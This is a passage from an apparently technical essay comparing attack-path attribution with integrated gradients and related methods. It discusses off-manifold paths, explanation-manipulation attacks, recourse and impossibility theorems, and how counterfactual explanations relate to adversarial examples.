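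The reply works for the formula, but it doesn't make the two methods interchangeable. A user who runs IG with a particular baseline has chosen the comparison. With an attack-path method, the comparison depends on what the attacker can easily change, which may be unrelated to the user's question. The links are the better answer if the filter's developer wants to know what was suspicious about this message, but the sender is the better answer if the developer wants to know how a spammer could get past the filter.

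The two questions also have different answers when a prediction has more support than necessary. In the loan example, the attack gave both the savings and the guarantor a score of zero, even though the approval required at least one of them.

### Paths that leave the data manifold

Another objection is that an attack passes through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has had little influence on the gradients. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are equal in every training example. The functions F = x_1 and G = x_1 + 10(x_1 − x_2) then give the same output on all the training data, so they have the same training loss. But the gradient of G is (11, −10), so an L∞ attack can lower G by 1 by lowering x_1 and raising x_2 by only 1/21 each. If the features stay equal, both must fall by 1. The attack therefore takes the shorter route off the data manifold, and its scores mostly reflect the coefficient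 of 10, which the training data doesn't constrain.

Zhuo and Ge make the same complaint about PGD. They require a good baseline to belong to the intended class, lie close to real data and be related to the input, and they say that PGD's end points usually don't lie close to real data. IG² therefore steers towards a real example, although this doesn't guarantee a realistic end point.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, control the whole path instead. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They then find the path between two codes that minimizes the total change in the reconstructed image, convert the codes on that path back into images, and add up the gradients along it. They report clearer maps that are harder to manipulate. They are wary of paths that follow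 the network too closely, and warn that Guided IG may stray into regions associated with adversarial examples.

A manifold path doesn't fully answer the objection. In the example above, the diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never leaves the data, but it gives the two features scores of 1 and 0 for F, and 11 and −10 for G. The totals agree, yet the individual scores still depend on the factor of 10. This happens because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, which means leaving the manifold even when the path does not. Giving a single score to a shared change in both features would avoid the problem.

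The method also loses some of the advantages of attack paths, because the user has to choose a baseline again and the path depends on the autoencoder instead of the classifier. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifier on reconstructed images, so the images along the path resemble the classifier's training data. If a classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, slightly blurred reconstructions could themselves differ from its training data.

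How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. An attacker can exploit the factor of 10, so anyone checking a network for security faults needs to know about it. Someone who wants to learn which symptoms predict a disease can ignore it, because the data would have supported F equally well.

### Many attacks, many maps

Mądry and colleagues showed with PGD runs that one input usually has many adversarial examples. Each example can give a different attribution map. A critic might object that if attack and attribution were one procedure, it should give a single map for each input.

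Averaging over attacks makes the map more reproducible but can hide whether an attack must change both features or just one. For example, suppose the function is x_1·x_2, the input is (1, 1) and the boundary is at zero. Lowering either feature to zero is enough, so one attack gives the scores (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The function (x_1 + x_2)/2 also gives (0.5, 0.5), but there an attacker who can't make a feature negative has to lower both. Listing the attacks separately would show the difference, much as the contrastive sets of the logic-based methods do.

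The alternative is a fixed convention, such as starting exactly at the input, using the Euclidean norm and taking steps of a stated size. This makes the result repeatable, but another norm would have given different scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and that each must specify some of five things: what counts as an absent feature, the reference input, the path, the range of changes considered, and how credit is passed backwards through the network. An attack determines the reference input and the path together. Non-uniqueness is therefore a reason to report the attack's settings rather than to reject attack paths in particular. It is a fair objection only to the claim that using the network to determine the baseline removes all arbitrary choices.

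### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

An attacker can also target the explanation. Zaher and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, looked for a small change that lowers the scores of the k highest-scoring features while the predicted class stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made the map resemble one chosen in advance. They minimised

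‖I(x_adv) − I(x_target)‖² + γ · ‖F(x_adv) − F(x)‖²

where I is the attribution map, F is the network's output and γ sets how strongly the attack must preserve that output.

These attacks work because an output can stay constant while its gradient turns. The inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves as tightly as a circle of radius 0.01, moving about 0.016 along it turns the gradient by 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues found high curvature in ReLU networks and, as a defence, replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function when computing the attribution map.

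Adding up gradients along a path gives only partial protection. With integrated gradients (IG), shifting the input shifts the midpoint of the path by half as much, so the path passes through slightly different inputs. If the model's output at the shifted input is unchanged, the attributions still have the same total and pass a completeness check, even if individual attributions have changed.

Attack paths have further weaknesses. Altering the input changes the first gradient, which changes the direction of the first step and possibly the class that the attack reaches. A larger share of a short path also lies near the altered input. If the manipulation affects gradients up to a distance of 0.1, it covers 18% of BIG's average path on the standard ImageNet network, which is about 0.55 long, but only about 0.05% of IG's path from a black image to a uniformly mid-grey one. The smoothing defence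 is also hard to apply to attack paths, because an attack on the smoothed network may not cross the original network's boundary. A direct test would run the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues against AGI, MFABA and IG, with the same limit on the change to the input.

Such manipulation no longer requires access to the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the network's predictions and explanations, and uses the explanation of one picture to alter that of another. To alter the explanation of a dog picture whose second most likely class is "cat", it takes the cat picture that the network classifies most confidently. It finds that picture's highest-scoring pixels with the attribution method under attack, then blends them into the dog picture. The blended pixels get 3% to 15% of their value from the cat picture.

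On ImageNet, this changed saliency maps, IG and DeepLIFT SHAP more than random noise of matching strength did, and a vision transformer was more vulnerable than a ResNet-18. However, a 15% blend can change a pixel by up to 38 of 255 brightness levels, far more than the usual attack budgets allow. Pesce and colleagues also measured change by the total absolute difference between maps, so doubling every score would count as a 100% change even though the ranking stayed the same.

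A fragile explanation can still be correct for the original input, since the network's gradient may really be different at the altered one. But fragility makes an attribution map poor evidence when the person supplying the input has an interest in the explanation, such as a company submitting test cases to a regulator.

### Advice that cannot be continuous

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that two reasonable requirements for attributions, recourse sensitivity and continuity, conflict. Recourse means that a person can change a decision by changing their own features. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can change their features enough to change the decision, moving them in the direction of the attribution scores leads to such a change. It is continuous if similar people get similar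 scores.

The theorem assumes that a person's benefit depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that some change of output would satisfy a person who isn't already satisfied, and that the allowed inputs contain a line segment longer than the distance the person can move. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

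The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise f by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. Anyone below −0.75 has to move left, anyone above 0.75 has to move right, and those in between can do either. The score must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between, and there it gives no direction even though moving by 2 either way would be enough.

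The theorem doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it covers attack-path attribution. Suppose an attack raises f(x) = x² by moving a distance of 2 along the gradient. It moves from 1 to 3 and from −1 to −3, and f rises by 8 both times. The attack-path score is 4|x| + 4, provided a tiny push starts the attack at x = 0. This score is continuous but doesn't provide recourse. It is positive on both sides of zero, so a person at −1 who followed its sign would move right, and moving right by up to 2 cannot raise f. The attack's movement, −2 for negative x and +2 for positive x, does provide recourse, but it jumps at zero.

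With two features, the scores can be discontinuous and also fail to show which way to go. In an example from Fokkema and colleagues, the function is ‖x‖ − 1, and a person inside the unit circle wants to get out. Near the centre, the shortest attack gives scores of about (1, 0) if the person starts slightly to the right, but (0.5, 0.5) if they start slightly along the diagonal, so the scores are discontinuous at the centre.

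Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first, because recourse is meant to help the person change the decision. They show that the conflict disappears if the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest such input is then unique and changes continuously with the starting point. Few neural networks meet this condition, so it is more practical to report several directions at once. The person at x = 0 would then learn that moving either left or right would work.

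### A theorem about complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for sufficiently rich classes of models, including neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input. Sarpong and Commey cite this result for the broader claim that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the result covers only complete and linear methods.

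The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so IG with a zero baseline gives a score of 1 for both at x = 1. The score therefore doesn't distinguish them, even though raising x slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g.

Attack-path attribution isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but its scores are no more informative in this case. An attack that lowers the output to zero moves the input left to 0 for f and right to 1.5 for g. The score is again 1 for both, because with only one feature, completeness determines the score from the two outputs. The end points 0 and 1.5 distinguish the functions, so a user who sees the adversarial example along with the scores can answer the question that can't be answered from the scores alone.

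### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

The question of whether attack and explanation are one procedure also applies to an attack's end point, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. An example of such an explanation is that a bank would have approved an applicant's loan if their income had been 3,000 higher. Programs find counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change to the input that gives the desired output, and many attacks work the same way. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and Explanation*, call the two formally equivalent. They argue that counterfactuals seem to explain decisions, while adversarial examples don't, because of what the changed features mean to people. An applicant understands what income is, but a viewer finds no meaning in a pattern of slightly altered pixels.

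Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two also differ formally. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. If the applicant really earned 3,000 more, approving the loan could be correct. Counterfactuals also have to stay closer to the original input. One that demands an unnecessarily large change is a poor explanation, whereas an attacker may accept a larger change if it still goes unnoticed.

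The first difference depends on a fact outside the network. The same program can produce the same altered application for both purposes, and whether that application is an adversarial example depends on whether an applicant with those features would repay the loan. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk et al., 2022) compares the algorithms. It gives conditions under which common methods from the two fields produce the same result, and bounds on how much the results can differ otherwise.

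Later methods don't always fit either category. Zhuo and Ge consider the end point of IG² neither an adversarial example nor a standard counterfactual. Yet the only difference they name between their search and an ordinary attack is that the attack keeps its result close to the input. Fokkema and colleagues use one definition for both categories, in which a person wants a preferred class to have a positive score. They also add limits on what the person can change. An applicant's age can only go up, for instance, but an attacker who submits false data has no such limit.

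Even if counterfactuals and adversarial examples were equivalent, attack-path scores would not be counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual shows which way each feature has to change, but steepest-descent scores do not. For example, an applicant who sees a high score for "debt" cannot tell whether to borrow less or more.
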